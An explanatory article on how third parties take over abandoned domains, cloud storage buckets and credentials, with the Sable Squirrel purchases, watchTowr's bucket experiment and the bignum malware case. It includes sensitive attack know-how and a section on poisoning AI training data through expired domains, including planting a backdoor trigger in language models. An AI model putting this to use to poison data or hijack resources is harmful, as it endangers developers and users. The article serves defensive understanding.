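# Third-party takeover of abandoned domains, storage buckets and credentials

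## What can be abandoned online, and what keeps pointing to it

People and organisations can lose control of domain names, storage space, accounts and the secret keys that let one program use another if they neglect them. Whoever currently controls such a thing is its holder. A holder abandons it by no longer paying for it, using it or watching it, sometimes on purpose because a project has ended, and sometimes by oversight. The links, settings and programs that use it keep doing so. For example, a laptop set to request software updates from an address every night will do so even if the company behind that address no longer exists. Any link, setting, program or person that still uses the abandoned thing is a live reference. A takeover occurs when a third party gains control of the abandoned thing and of whatever the live references send to it.

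In *Domain-Z* (2016), Lever, Walls and colleagues gave the name residual trust to the reputation that a domain builds up under earlier holders and that passes automatically to the next one. The new holder also receives the domain's traffic, like a new tenant who keeps getting the last tenant's mail. Benjamin Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, drew nearly the same comparison in The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, and added that some of the mail came from governments and militaries.

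### Domain names and DNS

A domain name, such as example.com, is a readable name for a place on the internet. Computers find each other by IP address, which is a number, so a visit to a website normally begins with a translation from name to number. The system that does this is DNS, the Domain Name System, whose concepts Mockapetris (1987), in *RFC 1034*, set out in a document that became an internet standard. For www.example.com the steps run as follows, in an example from Cloudflare's *What is DNS?*, a guide by a large operator of DNS servers:

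1. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a server that does the searching on the browser's behalf.
2. The resolver queries a root server, which returns the address of the server for names ending in .com.
3. The resolver queries the .com server, which returns the address of the nameserver for example.com. A nameserver stores a domain's records, and the domain's holder decides what those records contain.
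4. The resolver queries that nameserver, receives 93.184.216.34, and passes the number back to the browser, which then requests the page.

None of these steps checks who holds example.com. If the domain has a new holder since the last visit, the .com server returns the address of the new holder's nameserver, that nameserver returns a different number, and the browser loads whatever is there.

Domains change hands because holders pay for a limited term instead of buying them outright, and must renew before the term ends. The term is typically between one and ten years, according to *Renewing Domain Names* (2018) by ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. A registrar sells the name to the holder, and a registry keeps the master database for each ending, such as .com, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). ICANN's policy requires the registrar to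 try to warn the holder twice before expiry and once after. Lever and colleagues found that these warnings often fail, and one reason is that the only contact address on file may be an email address at the expiring domain.

After a waiting period that varies by domain ending, an expired name goes back on sale and someone else can claim it, which is called re-registration. Some buyers register expired domains the moment the registry releases them, a practice known as drop-catching. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, says drop-caught names make up nearly 20% of the new registrations it observes under generic endings such as .com.

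A domain's records can also point to resources that someone else owns. One common type of record makes a name an alias for another name, so that shop.example.com leads to a page on a hosting company's servers. If the shop closes and its owner cancels the hosting but leaves the record in place, it becomes a dangling record. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) defines dangling records as those that point to expired resources, and classes them as vulnerable when someone other than the intended party can control the resource.

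A domain holder can renew everything it owns on time and still be harmed when a domain it depends on expires. In 2012 Benedictine University, in the United States, kept its own domain, but two of the nameservers it relied on were under another company's domain, which expired. A lapsed domain stops working for a while before its release, partly so that the outage will alert its holder. At Benedictine the outage alerted nobody, because the university's other nameservers kept answering. A search-marketing company then bought the lapsed domain, and its servers directed the university's web and email traffic to an advertising site. The fault came and went depending on which nameserver handled a given lookup. Lever and colleagues, who describe the case, also found nearly a hundred expired domains in a survey of American university domain names.

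### Buckets, keys, recovery messages and registries

A cloud storage bucket is a named container for files on a provider's servers, which its holder can open to anyone with the link. On S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the bucket's name is part of its web address, so two customers cannot normally use the same name at once. Under AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules*, an ordinary bucket name becomes available to everyone once its holder deletes the bucket, and the next customer to take the name may receive requests meant for the deleted bucket.

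An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service to identify the account or project the request belongs to. Like passwords and access tokens, it is a credential, a secret that proves the right to use a service. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* describes keys as "bearer credentials", which means that anyone who steals a key can use whatever access it grants.

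An account recovery message is a code or link that a service sends to a user who can no longer log in. NIST, the US standards agency, allows services to send recovery codes to an email address, phone number or postal address that the user stored earlier. Someone who controls the stored address is therefore close to controlling the account. If it is an email address at an expired domain, anyone who re-registers the domain can request a new password and read the reply.

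Lever and colleagues found hundreds of contact email addresses under expired domains in the databases of the regional organisations that allocate IP addresses. Anyone who bought one of those domains could have reset the account's password and managed its network addresses, as some spammers had already done. NIST's rules are meant to guard against this by requiring a separate notice to the user after any account recovery. If the only other address on the account is the one that received the recovery code, a notice must also go by post.

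A package registry is a public store of reusable software components, or packages, which developers' tools download automatically. On Maven Central, the main registry for the Java programming language, a publisher proves control of a domain by adding a DNS record and can then publish under the reversed name, so whoever controls example.com can publish as com.example. The registry checks this only once. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) found that for 15% of these publishing names, the underlying period of domain ownership had already ended. Someone who re-registers the domain can repeat the check and publish a new version of a package that other software has relied on for years.

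### Claiming, copying and logging in

Third-party takeover can involve three different acts. A third party can claim a released name, such as an expired domain or the name of a deleted bucket. It can copy a secret, such as an API key, while the old holder still has it. Or it can log in to a dormant account, one that nobody uses but that still accepts a password.

Only one party at a time can hold a domain, so whoever registers an expired name keeps it from the old holder for as long as they pay for it, and ICANN has no authority to hand it back. The loss is at least visible. When the makers of the image editor GIMP failed to renew their domain, users noticed the outage within days and the project recovered the name before anyone else could register it. If a stranger had registered it first, the only remaining defence would have been to find and remove the references still pointing to it,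 most of which are on other people's machines.

When someone copies a key, the holder's own programs work as before, and any number of strangers can have the same key at once. Unfamiliar requests in the usage records may be the only sign of copying, so Google Cloud recommends monitoring key usage as well as deleting unneeded keys. Once the holder notices, the repair is far easier than with a domain, because cancelling the key cancels every copy.

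A dormant account remains in place with nobody watching it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, notes that people who have left an organisation are not there to see anything odd on their old accounts. An active user might wonder about a message they did not send, but a former employee's account no longer has that check, and somebody else has to remember that the account exists.

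These categories sometimes overlap. Someone who re-registers a domain to reset a password first claims the domain and then logs in to an account. On Maven Central, the previous holder of a domain may also keep some control, because the registry does not withdraw publishing rights when a domain lapses. According to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, the previous holder can keep publishing under the name after someone else buys the domain, and the new owner cannot remove the existing packages.

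### When a takeover does harm

Most things abandoned online are useless to a stranger. A takeover becomes harmful when three conditions hold: a third party can claim or copy the abandoned thing, or log in to it if it is a dormant account; a live reference to it remains; and whoever relies on it does not check who now holds it. For a key or a dormant account, the live reference is the service that still accepts it.

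An outside group ran an unofficial collection of multimedia programs for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, under a domain with "debian" in its name. Many users added the address to the list from which their computers fetched updates. The group moved to a new domain at the request of Debian's maintainers, and when the old one expired, a party unknown to the Debian community registered it. That party could now offer updates, including updates to the core of the system, to every machine that still had the old address on its list. Debian checked the files' cryptographic signatures, but as Lever and colleagues point out, users could ignore the warning. The maintainers ended up asking people to delete the address by hand.

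In *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, So, Miramirkhani and colleagues first ran a small test of how often live references to expired domains remain. They registered ten expired domains that had once been busy and ten that had not, and set up ten machines with no domain. Over a week, the formerly quiet domains drew no more requests than the machines without domains, which only automated scanners could find. Two of the formerly busy domains drew more than twice as many requests as any machine in the other two groups.

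So and colleagues then picked domains by their past traffic and registered 201 of them for $1,464.64, about seven dollars each. Over four months, the domains received about 650 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. The team judged that most of them posed no great risk and that a few accounted for the worrying traffic, including a service that university computer labs used for statistics and a component of many Android apps. The team had deliberately chosen names that drop-catchers had passed over, so professional buyers evidently do not take this kind of value into account. The traffic did not reliably fade with time.

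Browsers have no standard way to warn a visitor that a familiar domain has a new holder, partly because browser makers dropped a mechanism that could have flagged the change. It let a site tell browsers to expect a particular cryptographic key on later visits. They dropped it because it was hard to use and a mistake could lock visitors out of a legitimate site. The encryption behind the padlock symbol doesn't help, because the new holder is at the other end of the encrypted connection.

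The best evidence that repeated checks matter comes from Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, who compared systems that tie their own names to domains. The Ethereum Name Service, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, offers two methods. One records the link permanently after a single check, and 24% of those links had outlasted the domain ownership they were based on. The other checks the domain's records on every use, so an outdated link cannot survive. The rate for website security certificates, which expire on a fixed date, was about 3%, but that figure covers only newly created domains and is not strictly comparable.

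Stale links like these make attacks possible, but they don't prove that one has happened. The same study found new publishing activity under 214 Maven Central names after their domains had changed hands, and some of that activity may be innocent. Attackers do seek out old names, though. Lever and colleagues found that 27,758 of the domains that appeared on public blacklists between 2009 and the mid-2010s, or almost 9%, were listed after they had expired and been registered by someone new.

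Removing any one condition prevents the harm, and the holder is often best placed to do it. AWS advises customers to empty an unwanted bucket and keep it, so that nobody else can claim the name. Since March 2026 it has also let customers opt in to bucket names that stay reserved to their account even after the bucket is deleted, as AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* explains. Both remedies depend on the holder still paying attention.

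That dependence becomes a problem when the abandoned thing can act, as an AI agent can. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out tasks with little supervision, using keys, accounts, domains and packages of the kinds described above. It is abandoned if its operator loses interest, goes bankrupt or forgets about it while it is still running. An abandoned agent might keep running alone until a key expires or a bill goes unpaid. It might instead be captured, meaning that a third party gains the power to direct it by claiming a name it relies on or obtaining one of its credentials.

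## Expired domains bought for their old traffic: the Sable Squirrel purchases

Sable Squirrel, a group that runs pirate streams of live football, is the biggest spender on expired domains that Infoblox has identified. Infoblox names domain-hoarding groups after squirrels. According to its report *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026), the group controls more than 10,000 domains. Most of them support Vietnamese-language streaming sites that steer viewers to betting platforms. Infoblox believes the group also controls those platforms.

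Many of the 10,000 domains are lookalikes, which are cheap new registrations based on the group's streaming brands. The rest are expired domains that once belonged to other people. Infoblox found individual prices for about 160 of the expired domains, totaling just over $430,000, or roughly $2,700 each. It extrapolated from those 160 to estimate a total of more than $7 million, but it does not publish its calculation or say how many of the 10,000 had earlier holders. At $2,700 each, $7 million would pay for about 2,600 domains, a quarter of the collection. That is plausible, but domains with a traceable price may well cost more than the others, which would make the estimate too high.

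An expired domain keeps some trust, partly because other sites still link to it and because some security products treat a long history as a sign that a domain is safe. Sable Squirrel bought domains once used for a General Electric health campaign, the planned merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, a French football club and a Brazilian community bank. All of them now show football streams. It also bought the domain of Ve Interactive, a British advertising technology company that collapsed in 2017. Thousands of other websites still send requests to that domain every day, and Sable Squirrel can now choose how to answer them.

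A bad reputation passes to a domain's next holder in the same way. Lever and colleagues describe how the makers of a 2013 Christian film bought a domain that spammers had once used. Facebook's spam filter blocked the address, and the film's producer and fans accused Facebook of censorship.

Sable Squirrel starts using the domains it buys quickly. Among the expired domains that Infoblox could trace from purchase to first use, 24% went live on the day of purchase, about three-quarters within a week and 94% within two weeks. A site that still links to one of these domains therefore has only days to react after the sale. The group also times purchases around events. It bought about 12% of its known expired domains in May 2026, just before the football World Cup.

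### From football streams to command servers

In November 2025 the group began using some of its domains as command servers, the addresses from which infected machines take instructions. Infoblox confirmed 405 such domains, 86% of which the group set up in December. Many had already been streaming football for months or years. One had belonged to a maker of desktop 3D printers, and under Sable Squirrel it showed matches to visitors while it controlled infected computers. Infoblox found more than 31,000 malware samples that connected to the group's domains, mostly tools for stealing data and operating a computer remotely. Many carried the group's streaming brands in their file properties.

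About 12% of the networks that use Infoblox's cloud security service looked up at least one of the command domains. This may overstate the number of infections, since a football fan in the office could look up the same domains without being infected. The figure is also weak evidence for the value of old reputations. A single domain accounted for nearly 70% of the exposed customers, and its name looks like a blend of the group's own betting brands, so the malware would probably have reached most of those networks without any expired domains.

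Vietnamese authorities froze the main streaming sites of the Xoi Lac TV network in February 2026. In March they charged 30 people and seized assets worth about $12 million. Infoblox thinks it highly likely that this network and Sable Squirrel are the same, because brand names, page designs and one domain match, but it cannot confirm the link. Sable Squirrel almost stopped registering domains for one month, but registrations returned to their earlier level in March and passed it in April. Throughout this period, Infoblox's customers still looked up about 2,000 of its domains each month, and new command servers kept appearing.

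### How a buyer gets an expired domain

Many expired domains change hands without going back on open sale. For up to 45 days after expiry, a registrar still controls the domain and can return it to the registry without paying for another year. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) describes how registrars use this time to auction their customers' names. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, opened its auctions on the 26th day after expiry. If someone bid and the old holder did not renew, GoDaddy changed the ownership details, the registration continued, and the old holder received none of the money.

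A domain sold this way keeps its original creation date, so a filter that penalizes newly registered names will treat it as perhaps fifteen years old, with little to show that it has a new holder. Most of Sable Squirrel's purchases and spending went through GoDaddy, so many of the purchases were probably sales of this kind, although GoDaddy also accepts orders for names that have not yet been released.

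If nobody renews or buys the domain, the registrar deletes it, and after further waiting periods the registry releases it to whoever registers it first. Verisign, the registry for .com, publishes a list of names due for release over the next five days. The list does not give exact release times, so drop-catchers have to predict them. Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018), in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, worked out how to predict these times from eight weeks of data on 4.6 million .com names. They sorted each day's list in various ways and compared each order with the times at which names were re-registered. When they sorted by the date of the last change to each record, the earliest re-registrations fell along a nearly straight line, with none earlier than the line on the day they plotted. Verisign started at 2 pm Eastern Time and released the names in that order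 over about an hour.

Drop-catching services send the registry many requests around the second they expect a domain to be deleted. Each registrar can send only a limited number, so the services have set up many registrars. In February 2017, according to Lauinger and colleagues, three drop-catching services controlled 75% of all accredited registrars. The largest, DropCatch.com, had 1,252, each costing more than $4,000 a year in fees. In August 2016, more than 99.9% of attempts to create a .com domain failed, and failed drop-catching accounted for at least 80% of all attempts.

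Customers of these services place a backorder, an advance order for a name that someone else still holds. In 2017 a successful catch cost $60 to $80, compared with about $15 for an ordinary registration. If several customers had ordered the same name, the service auctioned it among them. Most auctions at DropCatch.com ended near the starting price, and only 3.9% of those for .com names passed $1,000, so Sable Squirrel's average of $2,700 is very high.

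### How many released names find a new holder

Infoblox's *Drop Something?* (2026) reports that an average of 50,400 previously used names a day were re-registered under generic endings in the first half of 2026. These names make up the share of nearly 20% mentioned earlier, and for .com the share was 24.5%. Adding country endings such as .uk brings the total to about 65,000 a day, but that number is less certain because many country registries do not publish creation dates.

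Infoblox keeps a record of every domain it has seen and counts a name when it reappears with a new creation date. It sets no limit on how long the name may have been unused, so the 50,400 include names that went unused for years as well as names that a service caught within a second. The count leaves out domains that registrars sold before deletion, because their creation dates do not change, so it would miss many of Sable Squirrel's purchases.

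These figures give the share of new registrations that have a past. To find the share of expired names that get a new holder, researchers have followed names forward from their release:

| Study | Names followed | Taken at once | Taken later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauinger and colleagues, 2016 data | 2.1 million .com names over four weeks | 10% on the day of release | about 16% by mid-December, some four months on |
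| Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, in *Panning for gold.com*, 2017 data | 28 million .com, .net and .org names over nine months | about 10%, mostly on the day of release | about 5 percentage points more over the next 29 days |
| Lauinger and colleagues, 2018 data | 4.6 million .com names over eight weeks | 9.5% within the same second | 13% within 24 hours |

The three studies found nearly the same rates, with about one released name in ten re-registered immediately and about one in six within a few months. None ran long enough to show how many names are ever re-registered, but Infoblox's count allows a rough estimate. If the 50,400 names re-registered each day are 20% of daily registrations, the total is about 250,000. Registrars usually delete slightly fewer names than they add; in August 2016, they deleted 2.2 million .com names and added 2.6 million. If the same ratio holds today,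 between a fifth and a quarter of released names are eventually re-registered.

The share of .com names that had a new holder on the day of release rose steeply with past traffic, from 5% of those with fewer than 1,000 recorded visitors to over 80% of those with more than 100,000. Miramirkhani and colleagues compared about 99,000 names that buyers took immediately with 874,000 that nobody had taken after two months. The names taken immediately were shorter, older (49 months on average, compared with 32), and more than five times as likely to have appeared in a ranking of the million most popular sites.

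Most buyers want the traffic for advertising or hope to resell the name. Miramirkhani and colleagues visited 375,537 caught domains a month after release and found that about 69% were parked, meaning they showed only adverts or an offer of sale. At most about 10% had real content. The team labelled 5,905 of the domains (under 2%) malicious.

This may understate the harm. Lever and colleagues studied 179 million domains that expired between 2008 and 2015. Those that reached a blacklist only after expiring did so 692 days later on average, so a visit after one month would miss most of them. They also found 238,279 domains that malware contacted only after expiry, though they treat this as a sign of abuse, not proof.

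The other reason is that parking has become more dangerous. In December 2025 the security news site Krebs on Security reported a study that found the vast majority of parked domains now redirect visitors to scams and malware. The study covered common misspellings of popular sites as well as expired names, so its result is not specific to expired domains. If most caught names end up parked, many people who follow an old link now land somewhere harmful, even when the buyer only wanted advertising income.

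### Valuable names that buyers overlook

Drop-catchers look for names that people might type, search for or want to own. They may overlook addresses that only software uses, which can be long and ugly and may never appear in a popularity ranking. To find their 201 domains among these overlooked names, So and colleagues looked for ones that had received at least a million DNS lookups before they expired. Competition was weak, but other buyers still took about a quarter of the names the team wanted.

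As in their first small test, the team identified automated scanners with servers that had no domain name, this time using 52, and then discounted the scanners' visits to the real domains. They also checked whether visitors asked for pages that had existed under the previous holder. More than 95% of the 201 domains received almost nothing but scanner traffic. A handful received so many genuine requests that at least half of all the internet addresses making web requests in the study belonged to old users. One had helped file-sharing programs find each other, and about 2.5 million addresses contacted it. Another had belonged to the statistics service for university computer labs, and 87% of the addresses visiting it were genuine.

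An opportunistic buyer can thus find a few very valuable names cheaply, but will also register many useless ones. Using the valuable names is harder, because the buyer has to work out what the old service did and how to imitate it, which So and colleagues acknowledge may take considerable effort for each domain.

The registry for .mobi names moved its WHOIS server, the public service that gives the details of a domain's holder, and let the old server's domain expire. In 2024 watchTowr registered that domain for $20 and set up a WHOIS server there. Within days, more than 135,000 systems had queried it because their software still contained the old address, including systems at companies that issue website security certificates. Some of these companies sent a confirmation message to the email address that WHOIS listed for a domain's holder. By returning its own email address, watchTowr could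 have approved certificates for other people's .mobi sites. It stopped before obtaining any, and the industry body that sets the rules for certificates later phased out this use of WHOIS.

### Expired domains in AI training data

Developers who train AI models on material from the web can also depend on expired domains. Publishers of large image datasets often released only lists of web addresses and captions, and left each developer to download the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that some of the listed domains had since expired. Anyone who bought them could replace the pictures that developers downloaded later. The team calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets for $60. They recommended publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of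 each image, so that developers could reject any file that had changed. However, developers would also lose images that a site had merely resized or compressed.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could train a language model to produce gibberish whenever a hidden trigger phrase appeared. That number was enough at every model size they tried, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If that holds for larger models and more harmful behaviour, an attacker needs a fixed number of pages rather than a fixed share of the web, and a few old domains with many pages could supply them. However, text datasets usually store the text itself, so a buyer would have to change the pages before someone collected them. The fingerprints that protect image lists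 would not help, because the first copy would already be poisoned.

### Defences for sites that embed other people's domains

Some websites load scripts from a domain that later expires. Infoblox describes a marketing service whose content domain lapsed after a larger company bought the startup behind it. Major media sites had embedded addresses under that domain, and for years those addresses returned nothing, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026 a group that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

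Browsers support a check called Subresource Integrity that can stop this kind of attack. The website lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each outside script, and the browser refuses to run a file that does not match. So and colleagues name it as a defence against certain forms of the problem. The check suits scripts that never change, but advertising and marketing companies update theirs often. Each update would break the match, so the check is least practical for the type of service in Infoblox's example.

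A site can also give browsers a list of the domains from which they may load content. This blocks content from unlisted domains, but a listed domain stays on the list after its owner changes. In November 2026 attackers exploited a vulnerability involving Optimizely, whose tools help websites test new features, and at least 178 leading sites served malware to visitors within a day. Experts told Krebs on Security that the damage was worse because few popular sites strictly limit where outside content may come from. The attackers did not need an expired domain, but the same lack of limits would have helped anyone who bought one that these sites still trusted.

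So and colleagues recommend that site owners watch for embedded domains that stop working. The outage before a release lasts at least 30 days, which leaves time to remove the reference. This warning can fail if the registrar sells the domain before deletion. Lauinger and colleagues note that registrars often point an expired name at a parking page in the meantime. A monitor that only checks whether the name still leads somewhere will miss the expiry, so site owners would need to check the content as well.

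Lever and colleagues built a program called Alembic that looks for signs of a new holder by searching DNS records for dates when a domain's servers, number of lookups and administrative details all changed together. Lauinger and colleagues doubt that it would catch every sale made before a domain is deleted, since the new holder may keep the same registrar or hosting company and change very little. Privacy rules have made new holders harder to detect by hiding most holders' names from public records.

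Site owners can avoid most of these gaps by deleting scripts they no longer need and serving their own copies of the rest. They cannot serve their own copy of a live service such as advertising, because its content has to come from the supplier's domain.

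## Deleted storage buckets that software still fetched from: the watchTowr experiment

In 2024 anyone with an AWS account could take the name of a deleted Amazon S3 bucket at almost no cost, whereas someone who wants an expired domain may have to outbid professional buyers. That November watchTowr, the company that had bought the old .mobi server's domain, began claiming the names of deleted buckets to see which programs still requested files from them.

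According to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, the project started when a researcher tried to open a PDF on a security vendor's website and got an error saying the bucket did not exist. Anyone who claimed the bucket's name could have put a different PDF there, which the team thought was a minor problem. But buckets also hold software containers, files for build tools, mobile apps and deployment instructions, and a false copy of one of those could do much more damage.

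The team used scanning functions from watchTowr's commercial product to search public material across the internet. For two months, the tool collected references to buckets and raised an alert when a bucket no longer existed. The team looked only for buckets that seemed to have belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology and security firms, or major open-source projects, because those have many users. When a name looked interesting, the team registered it in the ordinary way and did not try to catch names at the moment of deletion.

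The team ended up with about 150 buckets and turned on logging for each. The logs recorded the IP address that sent each request, the file requested and, in many cases, the program that made the request. Over two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests. The project cost a little over $400, including the fees for storing and searching the logs.

The team looked up who owned the IP addresses that sent the requests. The owners included NASA, US state governments, government networks in the UK, Poland, Taiwan and several other countries, military networks, banks, universities, a major payment card network and some cybersecurity companies. watchTowr did not publish which networks had contacted which bucket, so that nobody could use the list to pick targets.

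### Four kinds of request

Some requests were for an installer script. Installation guides for Linux software often give a one-line command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, so whoever controls the script can do anything the user's account can do. One such guide, for a code editor add-on, pointed to an installer for Anaconda, a collection of data science software. The address looked like Anaconda's own domain with Amazon's storage address added to the end. watchTowr could not tell whether Anaconda had ever held that bucket or whether somebody had made a typing mistake that other websites then copied. If it was a mistake, an attacker could have exploited it even though nobody had abandoned a bucket.

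Other requests were for files used by AWS CloudFormation, a service that reads a template describing servers, networks and access rights and creates them in the customer's account. Two makers of VPN appliances, which let remote staff into an organisation's network, had published links to templates in buckets that no longer existed. watchTowr did not name the companies. One had put "Launch stack" buttons on its public code pages, and user names in the logs showed that its own employees were still trying to use the templates. A hostile template could have given an outsider access to the account, deleted log entries or locked the customer's data for ransom, within the permissions of the person who launched it.

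The same company's appliances also seemed to fetch their configuration from a deleted bucket. AWS can start extra copies of an appliance automatically when demand rises, and each new copy needs a file with its certificates, keys and network routes. watchTowr saw large numbers of requests that looked like new copies requesting this file. Whoever supplied it would have had full control of the appliance and could have joined the organisation's network as if they were a member of staff, without any employee having to click on anything. This explanation is an inference, though a good one. The names of the access roles attached to the requests fitted it, but the team searched many versions of the appliance's software without finding the bucket's address, and the company did not answer when asked how it had happened.

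The Mac requests came mostly from Sparkle, a free framework that developers build into Mac applications to handle updates. These applications regularly download a feed, a small file that lists the latest version, where to get it and what has changed. One of them was Houseparty, a social network that shut down in 2021. Copies of it at almost 3,000 IP addresses were still checking for updates. Copies of GitUp, a tool for programmers, were checking from tens of thousands of IP addresses. Some of the Mac requests came from government and military addresses.

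### What signatures stopped

The harm an attacker could have done by claiming a deleted bucket depended largely on whether the software fetching from it checked signatures. A publisher signs a file with a private key, and the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who claims the publisher's old bucket does not get the private key, so an altered file fails the check.

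A large antivirus company had once distributed its Linux product through a bucket and had since moved to another address. Old installations, some of them at very sensitive organisations, still contacted the bucket through apt and yum, the standard package installers on many Linux systems. Both tools check signatures, so watchTowr concluded that it could not have delivered malicious software this way and treated the case as a sign of carelessness. As in the Debian multimedia case, the weak point is that users could ignore the warning when a signature check fails.

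Sparkle's *Basic Setup* explains that the update framework checks that a new version comes from the same author as the installed one, so a stranger's update should fail. But Sparkle did not require a signature on the feed, which contains the release notes that users see before they update. An attacker who took over the bucket could have written in them that automatic updating was broken and that users should download a fresh copy from a link.

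watchTowr backed this up with the case of HandBrake, a Mac video converter. In 2017 a developer at the software company Panic saw a note in HandBrake's update window telling him to download a full copy. He did so while one of HandBrake's official download servers was handing out an infected version, and Help Net Security's *HandBrake malware attack led to theft of Panic apps’ source code* describes the theft and blackmail that followed. watchTowr presents this as the same attack in real use. But the developer did not say that the attackers had written the note, and they had in any case broken into a download server. His experience is better evidence that a careful user will follow such a note than that anyone has forged one.

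watchTowr may also have been too generous to Sparkle. Among the fixes in Sparkle's *security and reliability* is one for a flaw that let an attacker swap a signed update for something else and get past Sparkle's own signature check. The developers repaired it in versions 2.6.4 and 1.27.3. The applications that watchTowr gave as examples reported older versions, including 1.18.1 and 1.24.0, so a hostile holder might have been able to install malware on some of those Macs after all. The team did not test this.

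Since version 2.9, Sparkle has let developers require a signature on the feed and the release notes. The setting is off by default, and it can only help copies of an application that include the newer framework, which a 2021 copy of Houseparty never will. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, made the related point that a developer who loses the bucket also loses the means of repairing the copies that still depend on it.

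Many downloads had no protection. Houseparty's installer was available directly from the bucket, and people were still trying to download it with web browsers. A public script for building BOSH, a tool that manages large numbers of virtual machines, downloaded a program from a deleted bucket and, without checking it, packed it into software meant to run on every machine that BOSH managed. Servers that seemed to belong to a global payment card processor requested a related BOSH program. A 2012 security advisory on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still linked to a patch in a deleted bucket. CyberScoop's *Here’s all the ways an abandoned cloud instance can cause security issues* describes the software that the patch was for as a control system for heating and cooling large buildings or communities. CISA removed the link when watchTowr told it.

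The case that worried watchTowr most involved Java build servers, which assemble finished software from components. These servers sent more than a million requests for files that list the components a program needs, many of them to a bucket that had once distributed a popular crash-reporting tool. A false list could have brought malicious code into the software those servers were building, and from there to its users. Build tools can check signatures on these files, but watchTowr thought it very unlikely that many did.

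### What eight million requests can prove

The 8 million figure counts requests, and one machine can send many. Sparkle checks for updates once a day by default, so a Mac left on for the two months would have sent about 60 requests. If every request had come from a daily check, about 130,000 machines would account for the total. The number of IP addresses would be a better measure of how many machines were involved, but watchTowr gave it for only a few applications.

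A single badly configured program can also produce far more traffic than this. Willison (2024), in *30th April 2024*, linked to the story of how Maciej Pocwierz created an S3 bucket whose name happened to be a placeholder in some widely used software. The bucket received about 100 million requests in one day, twelve times what watchTowr's buckets received in two months. Those requests were attempts to store files, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but they show that a raw count is a poor measure of danger.

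Some of watchTowr's traffic probably came from automatic checks, as did traffic to most of the expired domains that So and colleagues registered. watchTowr published no estimate of how much. The team took one request, for a complete virtual machine image, to be from somebody building a machine. But the program that sent it identified itself as a "box verifier" for a public catalogue of such images, so it may only have been testing whether a listed link still worked.

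The team served no harmful files, so it did not show that any particular machine would have run one. The evidence is strongest for cases like the BOSH script, where the code is public and has no check. It is weaker where the team had only a file name and an IP address. A government laboratory's address might belong to a production server or a researcher's test machine.

The sample does not represent deleted buckets in general, because watchTowr chose former owners with many users and then picked the bucket names that looked interesting. It did not publish how many references it passed over. Most deleted buckets probably get little or no traffic, as most expired domains do. watchTowr was looking for bad cases, and it found several very bad ones with little money and no special skill.

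watchTowr compared its position to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software, and claimed that its buckets could have done more harm. That seems too strong. The SolarWinds attackers got their code into the product before the company signed it, so the updates passed customers' signature checks. The holder of a reclaimed bucket cannot do that, and would mostly reach users whose software checks nothing.

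Old buckets stay useful to attackers for a long time. Emscripten, a tool that converts programs to run in web browsers, removed one bucket's address from its documentation in March 2015, and more than nine years later watchTowr still received requests for an installer the bucket had once held. The bucket may have been deleted some time after the documentation changed, so nobody outside Amazon knows how long its name had been available to register.

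### Real attacks through reclaimed buckets

Someone had used this method before watchTowr's experiment. The package bignum, on the JavaScript registry npm, included a part that had to be compiled for each type of computer, but versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 could download a ready-made copy from an S3 bucket during installation. By the time the bucket disappeared, around the end of 2022, few people still used those versions. A third party then claimed the bucket's name and put an altered file there, as GitLab's *Malware in pre-build binaries of bignum* (2023) records. Users could avoid the altered file by upgrading to version 0.13.1, which downloads no ready-made files.

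According to *Hijacking S3 Buckets* by Checkmarx, a company that sells software security tools, the altered file did the package's normal work, so users noticed nothing. It also collected user IDs, passwords, the computer's name and its environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials on a developer's machine. It sent the stolen data to the same bucket in an ordinary web request, using the field where a program normally gives its own name. A scan with VirusTotal, which runs a file past many antivirus products, found nothing wrong. Neither GitLab nor Checkmarx says how many victims there were.

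The bignum package was designed to cope without the bucket. If the download failed, the installation looked for a copy on the user's computer and carried on. This was sensible, but it meant the outage between the deletion and the takeover did not warn anyone who might have removed the reference to the bucket.

A similar attack had come to light a month earlier, although Checkmarx believed that nobody had seen one before. Old versions of fsevents, an npm package that detects file changes on Macs, also downloaded a prebuilt component from a bucket and built it locally if the download failed. OSV's *MAL-2023-462* (2023), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that an outsider claimed the bucket and in April 2023 began serving altered files, which seem only to have gathered information. According to Wiz's *fsevents supply chain attack* (2023), the outsider was reportedly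 a security researcher who wanted to show that the attack was possible. Nobody has publicly identified whoever took the bignum bucket.

Both cases were small, and the first may have been a demonstration. But they show that the danger exists outside security companies' reports, and they involved the type of unsigned download that made up watchTowr's worst findings.

After the bignum attack, Checkmarx searched open-source packages, found dozens that relied on deleted buckets, and claimed those buckets itself. Anyone who requests a file from them now gets a notice. If Checkmarx ever loses the buckets through neglect, others will be able to claim the names, and the old references will still be in place.

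### Amazon's response

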